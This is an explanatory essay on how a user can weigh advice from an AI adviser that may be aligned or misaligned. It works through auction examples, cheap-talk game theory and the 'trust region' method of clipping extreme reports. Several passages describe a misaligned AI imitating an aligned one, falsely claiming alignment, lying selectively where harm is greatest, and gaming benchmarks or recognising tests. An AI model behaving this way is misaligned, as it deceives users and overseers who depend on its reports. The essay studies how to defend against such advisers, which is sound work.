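# Credible advice from an AI that may be aligned or misaligned

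## Advice from a sender whose aims are unknown

People take advice from those who know more than they do, so they often cannot tell good advice from bad. Economists study this problem as strategic communication, in which one party knows something and sends a message about it, another reads the message and acts, and the two may want different things. An AI adviser fits this description closely. It may have read and calculated far more than its user ever could, and neither the user nor the company that built it can be sure what aims its training gave it. An *aligned* adviser wants what the user wants and reports what it knows, while a *misaligned* adviser has different aims.

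A buyer at an auction is considering a painting that comes up in ten minutes. As far as the buyer can judge, it is as likely to be genuine as fake. An AI adviser has studied the scans, the pigment analysis and the old sale records, and it knows the answer. The buyer asks whether the painting is genuine, and the adviser answers only "yes". The adviser probably wants the buyer to choose well, but it might want the opposite. The buyer has no time to ask anyone else and has never dealt with this adviser before. The buyer must decide how much to believe the answer and whether to bid.

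### The game

The auction can be modeled as a game. The *state* of the world is whether the painting is genuine or fake. The *sender* (the adviser) knows the state, or at least something about it, and has a hidden *type*, aligned or misaligned. It picks one *report* from the *report space*, the set of reports it is able or allowed to make. The *receiver* (the buyer) reads the report without seeing the type and chooses an *action*. The state and action together determine the receiver's *payoff*, for example 1 for bidding on a genuine painting or passing on a fake, and 0 otherwise. The *alignment probability*, written α, is the receiver's probability that the sender is aligned.

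Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, analyse AI advice with a game of this kind and make it more realistic in two ways. The sender may have only partial evidence, so it reports a probability ("80% likely to be genuine") rather than the auction adviser's yes or no. The receiver may also have private information. With probability α the sender is aligned and reports exactly what it believes, and otherwise it can send any report. They note that payoffs would be the same if the aligned sender strategised on the receiver's behalf instead of reporting honestly. Assuming honesty also gives the report "80%" a natural meaning, because the sender may be one who means it.

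The receiver's belief before the report is the *prior*. For the buyer it is 0.5. The belief after the report is the *posterior*, and *Bayes' rule* leads from one to the other:

P(genuine | "yes") = P("yes" | genuine) × P(genuine) ÷ P("yes")

The denominator is the total probability of hearing "yes", whether the painting is genuine or fake and whether the sender is aligned or not.

A misaligned sender might be *adversarial*, meaning that it tries to make the receiver's payoff as low as possible, in this case by always reporting the opposite of the truth. (Other misaligned senders have other aims and distort their reports differently.) Suppose α is 0.7 and there are a hundred such auctions, fifty with a genuine painting and fifty with a fake. Aligned senders say "yes" to 35 of the genuine paintings and "no" to 35 of the fakes. Adversarial senders say "no" to the other 15 genuine paintings and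 "yes" to the other 15 fakes. The buyer hears "yes" fifty times, and the painting is genuine in 35 of those cases, so the posterior is 35/50, or 0.7.

The posterior equals α only because the two states were equally likely beforehand. If nine in ten paintings were fake, the same "yes" from the same sender would raise the buyer's belief that the painting is genuine from 0.1 to about 0.21, so the buyer should still expect a fake.

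Even at 50-50 odds, a report can change a buyer's belief without changing the decision. A buyer who follows the report makes the right call 70% of the time, against 50% without it. Suppose, though, that buying a fake is four times as bad as missing a genuine painting. Bidding then makes sense only if the probability that the painting is genuine is above 0.8, and a favorable report raises it only to 0.7. The report is still *credible*, in the sense that it rationally changes the buyer's belief given what every type of sender would have said.

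### Cheap talk, equilibrium and babbling

Everything the adviser says here is *cheap talk*, meaning that sending a message doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff, the receiver can't verify the message, and it binds nobody. An art dealer's "trust me, it's genuine" is cheap talk. A written promise to refund the price of a fake is not, because it costs a dishonest dealer more than an honest one. In the classic cheap-talk model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the sender's aims differ from the receiver's by a constant bias. In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the sender is instead one of two types, chosen at random: one maximises the receiver's payoff and the other minimises it.

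In a cheap-talk game, the receiver's best way of interpreting reports depends on how the sender reports, and vice versa. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each side, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone and the receiver's beliefs follow Bayes' rule. In the auction with α at 0.7, it is an equilibrium for the buyer to bid on "yes" and an adversarial sender to reverse the truth. The buyer bids because 0.7 is greater than 0.5, and reversing the truth then does the most damage. If α is 0.3, these strategies are no longer an equilibrium. "Yes" would mean that the painting is probably fake, so a sensible buyer would do the opposite of what the adviser reports, and an adversarial sender would do better to stop lying.

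Cheap talk can also fail altogether through *babbling*, an outcome in which reports carry no information and the receiver ignores them. If an adviser answers "yes" about every painting, the buyer learns nothing and stops listening, and the adviser then gains nothing by answering differently. Ordinary cheap-talk games always have a babbling equilibrium, however well the two sides' interests match. Dworczak and Smolin's game rules out this kind of failure because the aligned sender always reports truthfully. Reports in their game carry no information only if the misaligned type misreports in exactly the proportions that cancel the information in the aligned type's reports. Dworczak and Smolin call this *jamming*.

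### Why the sender cannot vouch for itself

How much evidence a "yes" provides depends on who else might have said it. If α stays at 0.7 but a broken sender that tosses a coin replaces the adversarial one, genuine paintings get a "yes" with probability 0.85 and fakes with probability 0.15, so the posterior after "yes" is 0.85. The aligned adviser behaves exactly as before, yet its answer is more useful to the buyer, only because the other possible sender has changed. An aligned AI can therefore be honest and quite sure of its facts and still fail to get its knowledge across, because the buyer sees only the answer and has to allow for every sender that might have given it.

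Asking the adviser whether it is aligned tells the buyer nothing about its type. An aligned adviser says yes, and so does a misaligned one, because it gives whatever answer would earn the buyer's trust. Both types send the same reply with probability 1, so by Bayes' rule the buyer's probability that the adviser is aligned stays at 0.7. Cleverer questions have the same problem as long as the answers are cheap talk. If some phrasing did distinguish aligned advisers, a misaligned adviser that knew this would adopt it. Dworczak and Smolin use the same logic in their analysis. A message that no aligned adviser would ever send reveals that the sender is misaligned, so an adversarial sender can confine itself to messages that an aligned one might use.

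The argument assumes that a misaligned sender understands its situation and can imitate an aligned one. A cruder system might reveal its aims if asked. But a system can also be misaligned without representing that fact anywhere, and it would answer "aligned" more or less in good faith. The buyer could not tell that answer from an aligned sender's or an imitator's.

### Misaligned or mistaken

Here, a sender counts as misaligned only if it has different aims. In everyday use, the word often covers plain error too. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts an AI as misaligned whenever its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. Its examples include a model that misses the point and suggests walking to a car wash to avoid the traffic, and a model that lies because the lie serves a deeper goal. These are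 different problems for someone deciding how far to believe a report.

After a single "yes", an honest adviser that errs at random 30% of the time produces the same posterior, 0.7, as an adviser that is aligned with probability α = 0.7. The two differ over many answers. If each is asked about ten paintings, each gives three wrong answers on average. But the chance that all ten answers are wrong is about six in a million for the honest adviser, if its errors are independent, and 30% for the possibly adversarial one. Averaging over answers therefore protects against random errors but not against misalignment, because the adviser's type is the same for every answer.

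Better information also makes a misaligned adviser more dangerous, whereas it makes a mistaken one safer. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, point out that richer inputs normally improve a prediction system, apart from statistical problems such as overfitting. But the patient data that let an aligned AI find the people a treatment would help also let a misaligned AI find the people it would hurt. A misaligned sender can also adjust its reports to how the receiver uses them, and may lie only on the questions where lies do the most harm. A faulty sensor, by contrast, makes the same errors however its readings are used.

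### Advice and delegation

In the auction, the AI advises the buyer, who decides what to bid. Under *delegation*, the AI itself acts, for instance by placing the bid. Fudenberg and Liang model delegation with a designer who lets an AI choose which patients to treat. The designer receives no report to believe or doubt, so the safeguards must be set beforehand, by limiting the data the AI can use and fixing the share of patients to treat in each group. The model represents the designer's caution as a weight on the worst case, which corresponds to 1 − α for the buyer, though this worst case includes bad luck about what the data reveal as well as an AI with bad aims.

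A receiver who gets advice can combine it with other knowledge. Suppose the buyer judges authenticity correctly four times in five, independently of the adviser. If the buyer judges an item fake and the adviser with α = 0.7 says it is genuine, the buyer's belief that it is genuine is about 0.37, and the buyer passes. A buyer who keeps the decision is right 80% of the time, and one who hands it over is right 70% of the time. Advice may still change the decision in the earlier case, where a fake hurts four times as much as a missed opportunity. A buyer who judges the item genuine then has a belief of exactly 0.8, at which bidding and passing are equally good. A "yes" from the adviser raises the belief to about 0.90 and a "no" lowers it to about 0.63, so the buyer bids after a "yes" and passes after a "no".

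A receiver who has no knowledge of their own and does whatever the adviser recommends has in practice delegated the decision. Dworczak and Smolin remark that without private information, their receiver is in effect choosing which decisions to delegate to the adviser. Whether someone unsure of an agent's preferences should delegate or only listen to advice is an old question in economics, which Fudenberg and Liang trace to a 2002 paper by Wouter Dessein.

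### Why nobody can simply look up α

The buyer's 0.7 was an assumption, and Dworczak and Smolin likewise take α as known. For a real AI system, someone has to estimate α, and the best-informed attempts have not come close to producing a number.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released its *Risk Report* in August 2026. The company argues that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to pervade a model's behaviour without its knowledge. It treats context-dependent misalignment separately, which matters for advice because an adviser could be aligned on most subjects but misaligned on the one at hand. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings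 "low", up from "very low" in February.

The evaluation group METR then examined that part of Anthropic's case. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the document and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Still, the reviewers relied on Anthropic's own account and did not examine the models separately.

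Part of Anthropic's argument concerns ability, since its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". That kind of reasoning is of little use for estimating α. Expected harm is roughly the chance that a system is misaligned (1 − α) multiplied by the damage it could then do. A weak system with α at 0.7 therefore has the same expected harm as a system with α at 0.999 that could do three hundred times the damage. Someone taking advice needs to know the chance of misalignment itself, and limited capability reassures them less, because a system needs very little capability to answer "yes" in place of "no".

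Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for finding out whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. If it did, a good score is just another assurance from a sender of unknown type. So α is best treated as a judgment on which informed people will differ, and a rule for using advice is more useful if it still works when that judgment is somewhat off.

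### Limits on what the sender can report

A receiver who cannot find out the sender's type may still be able to limit how much a misaligned sender can mislead, for example by requiring its reports to agree with known facts. Suppose the buyer knows that one in ten of the auction house's lots is fake and asks about two hundred of them. An adviser that calls a hundred fake would contradict the known rate, so it has to name about twenty, though it can still name the wrong ones.

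The buyer can also guard against a misaligned adviser by restricting the messages it can send, either by insisting on a bare yes or no or by using a filter to remove certain answers. This prevents a long, persuasive and false essay on brushwork. It also loses useful information, because an aligned adviser can no longer mention that the painting is genuine but the signature was added later.

The buyer can also ask for reports that anyone can check. "It's a fake" is cheap talk on its own, but if the adviser adds that the blue in the sky went on sale forty years after the painter died, the buyer can check this against the pigment analysis and a reference book. If they confirm it, the buyer no longer needs α to judge that claim. The adviser still decides which checkable facts to mention and which to leave out.

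## Three kinds of misaligned sender and what each does to a message

A misaligned adviser's goal determines how it distorts its reports, and therefore how much a buyer can still learn from them. A *biased* sender, like the receiver, wants the action to depend on the state, but wants it shifted in one direction. An adviser on commission, for example, might want the buyer to pay more for a better painting but slightly too much for every painting. A sender that *pushes one action* wants that action whatever the state, such as a bid even on a painting it knows is fake. An *adversarial* sender wants the buyer to choose wrongly.

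### What a known bias does to reports

Bias is easiest to see when the action is an amount. Suppose the buyer knows that a painting is genuine but not what it is worth, and any value between $0 and $1 million is equally likely. Let ω be the value and a the bid, both in millions of dollars. The buyer's payoff is −(a − ω)², so the best bid equals the value. The adviser knows ω, and its payoff is −(a − ω − b)², where b is the bias. With b = 0.12, the adviser wants a bid $120,000 above the value, and the buyer knows this.

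Exact reports can't survive here. If the buyer believed them, the adviser would add 0.12 to each. A buyer who expected that would subtract 0.12, the adviser would then add 0.24, and so on. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the range of states into intervals and reports only which interval the state is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

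Take two intervals, "low" and "high", with the cut at t. After "low" the buyer bids the average of that interval, t/2, and after "high" the buyer bids (1 + t)/2. At a value of exactly t the adviser must be indifferent between the two reports, because otherwise it would also send the one it prefers for values just across the cut. Its ideal bid there is t + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the two actual bids:

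t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.12, the cut is at 0.26. The buyer bids $130,000 after "low" and $630,000 after "high". If the painting is worth $300,000, the adviser would like a bid of $420,000. That is closer to $630,000, so it says "high", although "low" would have served the buyer better. If the painting is worth $100,000, the adviser would like a bid of $220,000. Neither report produces that bid, so it says "low", because $130,000 is much closer to it than $630,000 is.

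With more intervals, the same indifference condition makes each one longer than the one below it by 4b. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses this case as a benchmark for language models and gives the length of the first of N intervals as (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N, which must be positive. At b = 0.12, three intervals don't fit, because the second and third would be longer than the first by 0.48 and 0.96, which add up to 1.44, and the whole range is only 1. The most informative equilibrium has seven intervals at b = 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. From b = 0.25 upward, the only equilibrium is babbling. A more biased adviser will prefer the higher bid even when the jump is larger, so the bids have to be further apart before it will ever choose the lower one, and fewer of them fit.

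Even two intervals help the buyer, whose average squared error falls from about 0.083 without advice to 0.035 with it. The adviser gains nothing on average from its bias, because the buyer allows for it and the average bid equals the average value. The adviser's average loss is the buyer's plus b², or about 0.050. If the adviser could commit to telling the truth, its loss would be only 0.014. Both sides would be better off, but once the adviser has seen a particular painting it is tempted to exaggerate, and the buyer knows that. The two-interval figures are the best case, because there is also a babbling equilibrium, in which the buyer learns nothing from the advice.

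A sender that pushes one action can't sustain even two credible reports of this kind. If "high" brought a larger bid than "low", it would say "high" about every painting, which is babbling. The exception is a sender that doesn't care which of several things the receiver does. An adviser who earns the same commission on either of two paintings, for example, has no reason to lie about which is better. *Robust Communication* (Barton, 2022) shows that a slight preference is enough to remove this exception. If one seller secretly pays slightly more, the adviser always recommends that seller's painting, and the recommendation no longer carries information about quality. A slight concern for the buyer can make informative advice possible again, though Barton finds settings where it hinders such advice.

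### Mixing each sender with a truthful one

Return to the auction with a yes-or-no answer and even odds, and suppose that a misaligned adviser pushes for a bid and always says "yes". Genuine paintings then always get a "yes", and fakes get one with probability 1 − α:

P(genuine | "yes") = 0.5 ÷ [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − α)] = 1/(2 − α)

A "no" can come only from an aligned adviser, so it proves that the painting is fake.

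If the misaligned type is adversarial, neither answer makes the buyer certain. At α = 0.6 the adversarial type always lies, and the buyer's belief moves only to 0.6 or 0.4. At α = 0.4, as at 0.3 earlier, if it always lied, the buyer could learn by believing the opposite of each report, so it sometimes tells the truth. In a hundred auctions, aligned advisers give 40 true answers, and adversarial ones give 50 false answers and 10 true ones. The reports are then true half the time, so the buyer learns nothing from them.

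| If misaligned, the adviser... | α | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always says "yes" | 0.6 | 0.714 | 0 | 80% |
| always says "yes" | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0 | 70% |
| is adversarial | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| is adversarial | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

So an adviser that is probably misaligned can still be quite useful if the buyer knows which way it would lie. Its usefulness also depends on the stakes. A buyer for whom a fake is four times as bad as a missed opportunity needs a belief of 0.8 that the item is genuine before bidding, and a "yes" from this mixture raises the buyer's belief to 0.8 only when α is at least 0.75.

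A biased adviser may still give a truthful yes-or-no answer. Suppose it values a right decision at 1, as the buyer does, but also gets 0.24 from any bid. If it knows a painting is fake, a bid gives it 0.24 and a pass gives it 1, so it tells the truth. If the extra were above 1, it would always say "yes". Its bias matters in close cases. If it puts the probability that the painting is genuine at p, it prefers a bid when p + 0.24 is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 0.38, while the buyer would want to bid only when p is above 0.5. If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a buyer who follows this adviser is right 73.6% of the time, compared with 75% with an aligned adviser that has the same evidence and 50% with no adviser.

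### Analysts with unknown motives

Stock analysts present investors with a similar problem. Some want to inform their readers, and others have reasons to push a stock's price up. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found that any uncertainty about an analyst's incentives makes full revelation impossible. Analysts with aligned incentives can credibly report bad news under certain conditions, but never good news. The two-answer auction shows why in a simpler setting, since a sender who wants a higher price has no reason to report "no" and sends many of the "yes" reports.

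When the painting can have a range of values, the buyer's doubt also affects what an aligned adviser would like to report. Let α be 0.6, and let the misaligned type add $120,000 to the true value. A report of $700,000 comes either from an aligned adviser when the painting is worth that much or from a misaligned one when it is worth $580,000. The buyer's best estimate is about $652,000. An aligned adviser that chose its report for its effect on the buyer would want to exaggerate too, to offset the discount, and the buyer would then have to discount further. Reporting in coarse categories stops this escalation. Morgan and Stocken show that rating systems like those brokerages commonly use arise as equilibria of their model, without anyone imposing them.

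### When revealing the bias hurts

Knowing the adviser's bias doesn't always help the buyer. In *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, Li and Madarász (2008) compared a rule that makes an expert disclose its bias with one that leaves the bias hidden, and found many situations in which hiding it can leave both sides better off.

In the painting example, suppose the adviser's bias is equally likely to be +0.12 or −0.12. If the buyer learns which, the two-interval equilibrium above or its mirror image applies, with an average squared error of 0.035. If the buyer doesn't, there is an equilibrium in which "low" brings a bid of about $264,000 and "high" one of about $736,000. The midpoint between these bids is $500,000, so an adviser biased upward switches to "high" at a value of $380,000, and one biased downward switches at $620,000. The buyer's error falls to about 0.028, and the adviser's loss falls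 from 0.050 to 0.029. Disclosure hurts both because a buyer who knows the direction of the bias corrects for it, which pushes the switching point further from the middle. Li's *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* shows more generally that when the direction of the bias is unknown, disclosing it never benefits the expert or the decision maker.

An expert's silence can also mislead. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers experts who sometimes have no information, in which case they say nothing. A decision maker who knows that the expert is biased upward suspects that silence hides bad news, and so acts too pessimistically when the expert had nothing to report.

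Knowing an AI adviser's type can still be useful, because disclosing it does harm only when the bias is modest. In the two-answer auction with α = 0.6, a buyer who learned the type would follow an aligned adviser, ignore a misaligned one, and be right 80% of the time. Without knowing the type, the buyer would also be right 80% of the time if the misaligned type always says "yes", but only 60% of the time if it is adversarial.

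The buyer would in any case need to learn the bias from someone other than the expert. In *Communicating Bias*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar (2024) study a single expert that announces whether its bias is high or low before it sees the state. An expert with a high bias gains by claiming a low one, since the buyer then corrects less. If the buyer rewarded an admission of high bias by responding more finely to the expert's later advice, any reward large enough to keep the high-bias expert honest would also tempt the low-bias expert to claim a high bias. They therefore find no pure-strategy equilibrium in which a lone expert reveals its bias and the buyer then listens to its advice.

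### Senders who are truthful only some of the time

So far the misaligned adviser has chosen its words after seeing the painting. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender instead chooses a reporting rule in advance, and the receiver knows the sender must follow that rule. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies an intermediate case, in which the sender announces a rule and the report follows it with some probability. Otherwise the sender picks the message freely.

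In their example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and asks the central bank for a report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can invest 2, 1 or nothing. Investing 2 earns 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while investing 1 earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. The firm therefore invests 2 only if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4.

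If the bank is sure to follow the announced rule, the leader's best choice is a report that is right three times in four. The firm invests 2 after good news and 1 after bad news, for an average of 3/2. Its expected profit is 1/4, the same as it would earn with no report.

If the bank follows the rule only two times in three, and the leader dictates good news otherwise, the old report would no longer persuade the firm to invest 2, so the leader has to order a fully accurate one. This produces the same mixture as the adviser that always says "yes" when misaligned, so the formula 1/(2 − α) applies. At α = 2/3 it gives 3/4, which is just enough for the firm to invest 2 after good news. The firm invests nothing after bad news. Average investment drops to 4/3, but the firm's profit rises to 1/3. Lipnowski and colleagues call this *productive mistrust*. A sender whom people trust less may have to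 offer better information to be believed.

This benefit disappears if the probability falls even slightly below 2/3, because no report can then get the firm to invest 2. The leader does best by communicating nothing, so average investment drops to 1 and the firm's profit falls back to 1/4. Lipnowski and colleagues show that such collapses can happen, for some prior and some level of credibility, whenever what the sender wants conflicts at all with what the receiver would do if fully informed. They rarely happen right at full credibility.

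Min (2021) lets the sender's preferences depend on the state, as a biased adviser's do. According to Lipnowski and colleagues, Min shows that a higher chance of being bound to the rule never hurts the sender, and that in Crawford and Sobel's uniform case some chance of being bound is strictly better for both sides than none. This fits the losses worked out above, where the biased adviser too would have gained from being unable to exaggerate. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) reports that laboratory subjects also respond to commitment roughly as such models predict, though not all of them do.

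The probability in these models is the chance that a report follows the rule, which serves the sender, so it is not quite the same as α. Productive mistrust works only because the leader knows how little the firm trusts the bank and orders a more accurate report. An aligned AI adviser that already reports everything it knows can't give a suspicious user any more information.

### What a known misaligned sender can leave the receiver

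Even a sender that is certainly misaligned may have to reveal some useful information if it commits to a reporting rule. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) bounds how much. In auction terms, there are n paintings, each genuine or fake. The buyer tries to make as many right decisions as possible, while the AI tries to get as many bids as possible. The buyer knows the AI's rule and, when a painting is equally likely to be genuine or fake, may break the tie in the AI's favor by bidding.

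Let R₀ be the number of right decisions the buyer expects to make from the prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos prove that under any rule that is best for the AI, the buyer's expected number is at most (n + R₀)/2, so the buyer gains at most half of what perfect information would add. Since a buyer can always expect to get at least half the paintings right by guessing, this number is at most 3R₀/2.

The proof uses a trade-off between bids and right decisions. Each painting earns one point if the buyer is right about it and one if the buyer bids. A genuine painting earns at most two points and a fake at most one, so beyond a certain number of bids, each extra bid means one fewer right decision. Yachbes and Tardos show that the AI can always obtain plenty of bids with a rule it can use whatever the prior. The AI shows the buyer two lists of which paintings are genuine, the true one and a decoy drawn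 at random from the prior, without marking which is which. Each list is equally likely to be true, so the buyer is willing to bid on every painting marked genuine on either list. The AI's best rule must win at least as many bids, so the trade-off limits how many decisions the buyer can get right.

Suppose there are ten paintings, each with a 40% chance of being genuine. A buyer who passes on all of them expects to make six right decisions, so the bound is eight. But if the paintings' authenticity is independent, the buyer gains nothing. The AI recommends every genuine painting and two-thirds of the fakes, so each recommended painting is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and the buyer still expects six right decisions. The buyer can gain only if the paintings' authenticity is correlated, because a recommendation about one then reveals something about the others. Yachbes and Tardos construct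 a six-item case in which the buyer gains about 26% (a ratio of 39/31), so the maximum gain is between that and the 50% their bound allows.

The bound is an upper limit, and it depends on the receiver knowing the sender's rule. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is the better model for language models, because they give advice after seeing the facts and can't commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. Even if training acts as a sort of commitment by fixing a deployed model's behaviour, a user who doesn't know the resulting rule can't interpret the model's reports as the theorem requires, and may do worse than with no advice.

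### Whether to assume an adversary

Dworczak and Smolin note that related models usually give the misaligned sender preferences that don't depend on the state, like the leader who always wants more investment. They instead assume an adversary because a user of an opaque system may not be able to tell whether its advice is noisy, biased or actively harmful. A policy that is optimal against the worst behaviour provides a guarantee that also holds for every other behaviour, so no one has to believe that the AI is malicious.

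In the two-answer auction, for example, a buyer who follows the adviser at α = 0.6 will be right at least 60% of the time, whatever misaligned advisers do. At α = 0.4, a buyer who assumes that a misaligned adviser always says "yes" to push for bids will follow the advice and expect to be right 70% of the time. If misaligned advisers are adversarial instead, the buyer will be right only 40% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A buyer who makes the opposite mistake, ignoring the advice when misaligned advisers only push for bids, will be right 50% of the time instead of 70%.

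The assumption also changes which reports the receiver should believe. If an adviser would only ever lie to make a product look better, its "no" is conclusive, and a buyer who assumes an adversary loses that information. When reports are probabilities, Dworczak and Smolin find that the receiver takes moderate reports at face value and discounts extreme ones (the next section covers by how much). A constant bias instead makes reports less informative across the whole range. A receiver with good reason to think the adviser leans in a particular direction, such as knowing that it earns a commission, would be wrong to treat it as an adversary.

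The stronger objection is that real misalignment may be partial. Take again the adviser that gets an extra 0.24 from any bid and has only partial evidence. With α at 0.4, a buyer who prepares for an adversary ignores the advice and is right half the time. If every misaligned adviser is only this biased, a buyer who follows the advice is right about 74% of the time, so preparing for the worst case loses nearly all the benefit of the advice.

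A compromise is to split the misaligned share among different kinds of adviser. If the buyer thinks that 40% of advisers are aligned, 40% are mildly biased and 20% are adversarial, following the advice leads to the right decision about 64% of the time. But this gives up the guarantee, because if all the misaligned advisers are adversarial, the figure is 45%, five points worse than with no advice. Whether to take that risk depends on how much harm a wrong decision does and how well anyone can know the shares.

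## How far to follow a report: the trust region

Suppose the painting is worth $1 million if it is genuine and nothing if it is fake, and the buyer must decide what to bid. The adviser reports that it is 95% likely to be genuine. A buyer who was sure the adviser was aligned would bid $950,000. One who was sure it was adversarial would ignore the report and bid $500,000. For a buyer who is unsure, Dworczak and Smolin's answer is to follow moderate reports exactly and cut extreme ones back to a limit that depends on α. In the example below, with α at 0.8, the upper limit is 0.674, so the buyer bids $674,000 whether the adviser reports 70%, 95% or 100%.

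### What the receiver maximises

As before, the adviser reports its true belief with probability α and can otherwise report anything. The receiver may also have a private signal that the adviser can't see and that is independent of the adviser's evidence given the state.

The receiver chooses a rule for what to do after each report, given the private signal, and judges each rule by its *worst-case payoff*:

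α × (expected payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff any way of reporting could cause)

The receiver knows α and how often the adviser holds each belief, but assumes nothing about how a misaligned adviser reports. The formula resembles a criterion that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, which weights the best case against the worst. Here the weight is a probability, and an honest adviser replaces the best case.

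### Reports inside and outside the region

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to one with a *trust region*, a connected set of beliefs that the receiver takes at face value. If the reported belief is in the region, the receiver combines it with any private information by Bayes' rule and acts on the result. If it is outside, the receiver does the same with the closest belief in the region. When there are only two states, the region is an interval around the prior, and the receiver replaces any report beyond the interval with the nearer endpoint.

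"Closest" here refers to *Bregman distance*, which measures how much a wrong belief costs. Let U(m) be the receiver's expected payoff from acting optimally on belief m when m is correct. The distance from m to another belief m′ is

D(m, m′) = U(m) − U(m′) − ∇U(m′) · (m − m′)

where ∇U is the slope of U. The last two terms together are the payoff from acting on m′ when m is correct, so D is what the receiver loses by acting on the wrong one. For the bidder, let the payoff again be −(a − ω)², where a is the bid in millions and ω is 1 for a genuine painting and 0 for a fake. The best bid equals the belief, U(m) is −m(1 − m), and the distance is simply (m − m′)². In other decisions the distance from m to m′ can differ from the distance from m′ to m, because one mistake can cost more than its opposite.

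An adversarial adviser uses the same distance to pick the trusted belief furthest from its actual belief, because the receiver loses most by acting on that one.

### Why clipping is optimal

The proof uses *state-contingent payoffs*, the payoffs of a given response in each possible state. A bid of 0.7 has a payoff of −0.09 if the painting is genuine and −0.49 if it is fake. For an adviser who thinks the painting is genuine with probability m, the bid's expected payoff is −0.09m − 0.49(1 − m).

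Some responses are not optimal for any belief. A buyer who tosses a coin between bidding 0.3 and 0.7 has an expected payoff of −0.29 in either state, while a bid of 0.5 gives −0.25 in either state. Replacing the coin toss with the bid of 0.5 therefore raises the buyer's payoff whether the adviser is aligned or misaligned. Every such response can be replaced with a better one in the same way, so an optimal rule needs only responses that are optimal for some belief. The beliefs for which its responses are optimal make up the trust region.

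A misaligned adviser can send any report it likes, so the damage it can do depends on which responses are available, not on which report triggers which response. The receiver can therefore match reports to responses with only the aligned adviser in mind. When an aligned adviser reports a belief, the best available response is to act on that belief if it is inside the trust region, and otherwise to act on the closest belief that is.

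We still need to show that the region has no gaps. Suppose the buyer is willing to bid 0.3 or 0.7 but nothing in between. Whatever a misaligned adviser believes, at least one of those bids is as bad for the buyer as the coin toss, and so worse than a bid of 0.5. If the buyer also allows a bid of 0.5, a misaligned adviser won't want to use it, and the buyer benefits whenever an aligned adviser believes 0.5. Filling every gap this way gives a connected region.

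With three or more states, the trust region may not be convex. A straight line between two trusted beliefs may pass through beliefs that a misaligned adviser could exploit, so the receiver can't always trust every belief on the line. The straight-line argument works for payoffs instead, because an adviser's expected payoff is linear in them. Dworczak and Smolin do not expect a tractable description of the region's shape in general.

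### Finding the endpoints

A wider region makes better use of an aligned adviser but gives a misaligned one more room to do harm. To find the best width, we assume the adviser's belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the prior ½. By symmetry, the region runs from ½ − h to ½ + h for some h. An adversarial adviser tries to bring about the highest possible bid if it thinks the painting is probably fake, and the lowest if it thinks the painting is probably genuine.

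High reports, those at or above ½ + h, then come from aligned advisers with beliefs that high and from adversarial ones with beliefs below ½. If ½ + h is the right belief to act on after a high report, it must equal the average belief of this mixed group. That condition simplifies to

α(½ − h)² = (1 − α)(¼ + h)

and its solution is

h = [1 − √(1 + α − 2α²)] ÷ 2α

At α = 0.8 this gives h = 0.174 and a region from 0.326 to 0.674. A count over a thousand auctions confirms the upper end. There are 800 aligned advisers, and about 261 of them report more than 0.674. Their beliefs average 0.837, so about 218 of those paintings are genuine. Of the 200 adversarial advisers, 100 believe that the painting is probably fake and send a high report. Their beliefs average 0.25, so 25 of those paintings are genuine. In total, 243 of the 361 paintings that get a high report are genuine, or 67%.

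The table shows the region for several values of α, with the buyer's expected squared error if misaligned advisers choose their reports to maximize it. The error is 0.250 for a buyer who ignores the adviser and 0.167 for one whose adviser is certain to be aligned.

| α | Trust region | Aligned reports inside it | Error with the trust region | Error if the buyer follows every report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
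| 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0% | 0.250 | 0.458 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 10% | 0.247 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 22% | 0.239 | 0.342 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 35% | 0.225 | 0.283 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 52% | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 84% | 0.172 | 0.173 |

At 0.6 the advice is barely worth having. At 0.8 a buyer who believes everything does worse than one who listens to nothing, and believing everything becomes the better of those two only when α is above 6/7, or about 0.86. The trust region beats both at every α between 0.5 and 1. (With two states it shrinks to the prior at 0.5, though the lowest useful α can be smaller when there are more states.)

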